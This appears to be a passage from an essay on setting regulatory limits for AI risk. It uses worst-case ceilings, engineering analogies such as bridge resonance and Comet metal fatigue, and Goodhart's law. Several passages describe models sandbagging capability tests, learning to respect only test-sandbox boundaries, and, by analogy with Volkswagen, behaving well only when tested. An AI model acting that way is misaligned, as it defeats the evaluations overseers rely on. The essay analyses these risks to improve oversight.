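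Even if the ceiling on risk never falls as a quantity increases, limiting that quantity may be useless. If a single very dangerous system exists at a low value, the ceiling is high from there on, and no practical limit provides protection. Pretraining loss has this problem, since o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite its higher loss. Direct measures of capability are better candidates because ability limits how much damage a badly behaved model can cause. For example, a model that can't find software flaws can't use them to break into a network, whatever it is inclined to do. The sandbox results therefore don't refute capability limits, though they show that such a limit will stop some well-behaved models.

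The ceiling is hard to estimate because it covers every system someone could build below the line, including those nobody has built. Testing existing models can only show that the ceiling is at least as high as the worst of them. Suppose that 2 percent of the ways to train a model at a given value produce a dangerous one. A random sample of 30 models would then have a 55 percent chance of including no dangerous ones, and it would take a sample of about 150 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Few developers have trained that many leading models, and they don't choose their training methods at random.

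The ceiling also has to cover the least protected version of each model. Fable and Mythos have the same measured value, so the ceiling at that value depends on Mythos, the less protected of the two, or on a stolen copy with no safeguards. The ceiling also rises over time as people learn to get more out of existing models and to train better ones with the same compute.

A regulator could make the ceiling easier to estimate by applying it to fewer systems, for example only models that a licensed developer trains by known methods and runs with stated safeguards. Builders similarly rely on the published strength of a certified grade of steel. The ceiling would not apply to uncertified systems, and someone would have to keep those out of use.

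The risk that only 5 percent of systems exceed is easier to estimate than the maximum, but it can fall when the line is raised to admit more systems. If 2 of the 20 systems below the line are dangerous, 10 percent exceed a tolerable risk, so the figure is too high. If raising the line then admits 80 harmless systems, the dangerous share drops to 2 percent and the figure falls to a tolerable level, even though both dangerous systems are still below the line.

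### Resonance and metal fatigue

Engineers also work with quantities in which risk is not monotone. A bridge has a natural frequency at which it tends to swing, and a rhythmic push at that frequency moves it much further than a faster push of the same strength. For a simple structure, the movement compared with that from a steady push is

amplification = 1 ÷ √( (1 − r²)² + (2ζr)² )

where r is the frequency of the push divided by the natural frequency, and ζ is the damping, or how quickly the structure absorbs the motion.

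| Frequency of the push ÷ natural frequency | Amplification with light damping (ζ = 0.05) | With heavier damping (ζ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Engineers respond by keeping the natural frequency well away from the frequencies they expect, or by adding damping, as they did on London's Millennium Bridge after it swayed under the crowds at its opening in 2000. Damping lowers the largest response but hardly changes the response at other frequencies. Aircraft rules are even closer to the worst-case approach. Airflow can make a wing vibrate until it breaks, an effect called flutter. US rules require large airliners to be free of flutter at every speed up to 15 percent beyond their design dive speed, so a plane that flutters at a lower speed fails even if it is stable at the top speed.

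Because of metal fatigue, a part that has carried a load many times is more likely to fail under it than an identical part that has carried it less often. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 pressurized flights. The designers had aimed for a cabin that could withstand 2.5 times its working pressure, and they had tested a section at twice its working pressure. This was a generous safety factor against bursting, but repeated pressurization cracked the metal at stresses it could easily have withstood once. The overload test had also made the test section more resistant to fatigue, so it survived many more cycles than the planes in service did.

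Engineers learned to count cycles as well as load. A simple rule adds up the share of a part's life that each level of stress has used:

damage = n₁ ÷ N₁ + n₂ ÷ N₂ + …

Here n is the number of cycles a part has gone through at a given stress, and N is the number that would break it at that stress. A part that has gone through 500,000 of 1,000,000 cycles at low stress and 30,000 of 100,000 at high stress has a damage of 0.8, and engineers expect it to fail when the damage reaches about 1. Because the rule is imprecise, they also inspect for cracks and retire parts early.

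In both cases engineers either found the mechanism and then chose a quantity that tracked it, or designed for the worst point in a range. AI researchers can design for the worst point before they understand the mechanism, but they will be much less sure where that point is. A test pilot can fly an airliner through its whole range of speeds, whereas models with the same training compute can differ in thousands of ways.

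### Several quantities at once

If a system has to stay below two limits, the group of permitted systems shrinks. The worst-case ceiling for the combination can't be higher than the lower of the two separate ceilings:

C(x, y) ≤ the smaller of C₁(x) and C₂(y)

Adding a limit never makes the permitted systems more dangerous, as long as the original limits stay in force and developers don't change what they build. A limit on loss might stop a model with a pretraining run as large as GPT-4.5's, and a limit on capability would stop one that reasons like o3. Pachocki and Kaplan both favor using several measures.

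Using several limits together, like using a panel of reviewers, causes more false alarms. If five limits each wrongly stop 10 percent of harmless models, and their errors are independent, together they stop 41 percent. A company whose harmless models keep being stopped will press to relax the limits. The gain in safety also depends on the measures failing for different reasons. A model that deliberately does badly on one capability test can do badly on five, so a regulator would do better to combine such a test with training compute, which the model can't alter.

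Averaging the measures into one score is worse, because a good result on one can then make up for a bad result on another, as though a thick beam could compensate for a cracked bolt. A more useful combination follows the way harm arises:

expected harm = opportunities × misbehavior rate × harm per incident

Deployment records can supply the number of opportunities, tests such as Siren give evidence about the rate, and capability tests help put an upper bound on the harm per incident. Estimating these factors separately would have distinguished the two Mythos results, a falling rate of misbehavior and a growing ability to do damage. No factor in the product has a reliable estimate yet.

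### When a measure becomes a limit

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. He was writing about the money supply, but the reasoning applies to any limit that is burdensome for companies to obey. Once such a limit exists, companies benefit from every method that gives them more capability at the same measured value, whereas before they had no reason to separate the two.

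A limit on pretraining loss could make loss a worse predictor of capability even if no one cheats. Suppose capability follows a bell curve among models with the same pretraining loss. A company that trains one model can expect average capability, but a company that tries 100 training methods and keeps the most capable model can expect a result about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Researchers who estimated the link between loss and capability from models built before the limit would badly underestimate the capability of models built under it. The same search pushes models toward the worst-case ceiling, so dangerous combinations that were rare without it may become common.

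Training can also make measures of behavior less reliable. O'Rahilly and Kaviani write that Anthropic uses Siren to find concerning behavior and decide what to address, which is sensible. But if developers keep training models until they pass, the models may learn to respect the boundaries of sandboxes like Siren's rather than boundaries in general. Anthropic's researchers think that training on such limits may already explain part of the improvement. Keeping some scenarios out of training and replacing them often would help show how far the good behavior extends.

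A well-defined quantity, a legal limit and a standard test did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on diesel emissions. The company programmed its cars to recognize the official test and run cleanly only while it lasted. The cars passed for years, though on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by measuring exhaust during normal driving. An outside auditor could similarly compare an AI model's test results with records of what it does in use, but AI companies hold nearly all of those records.
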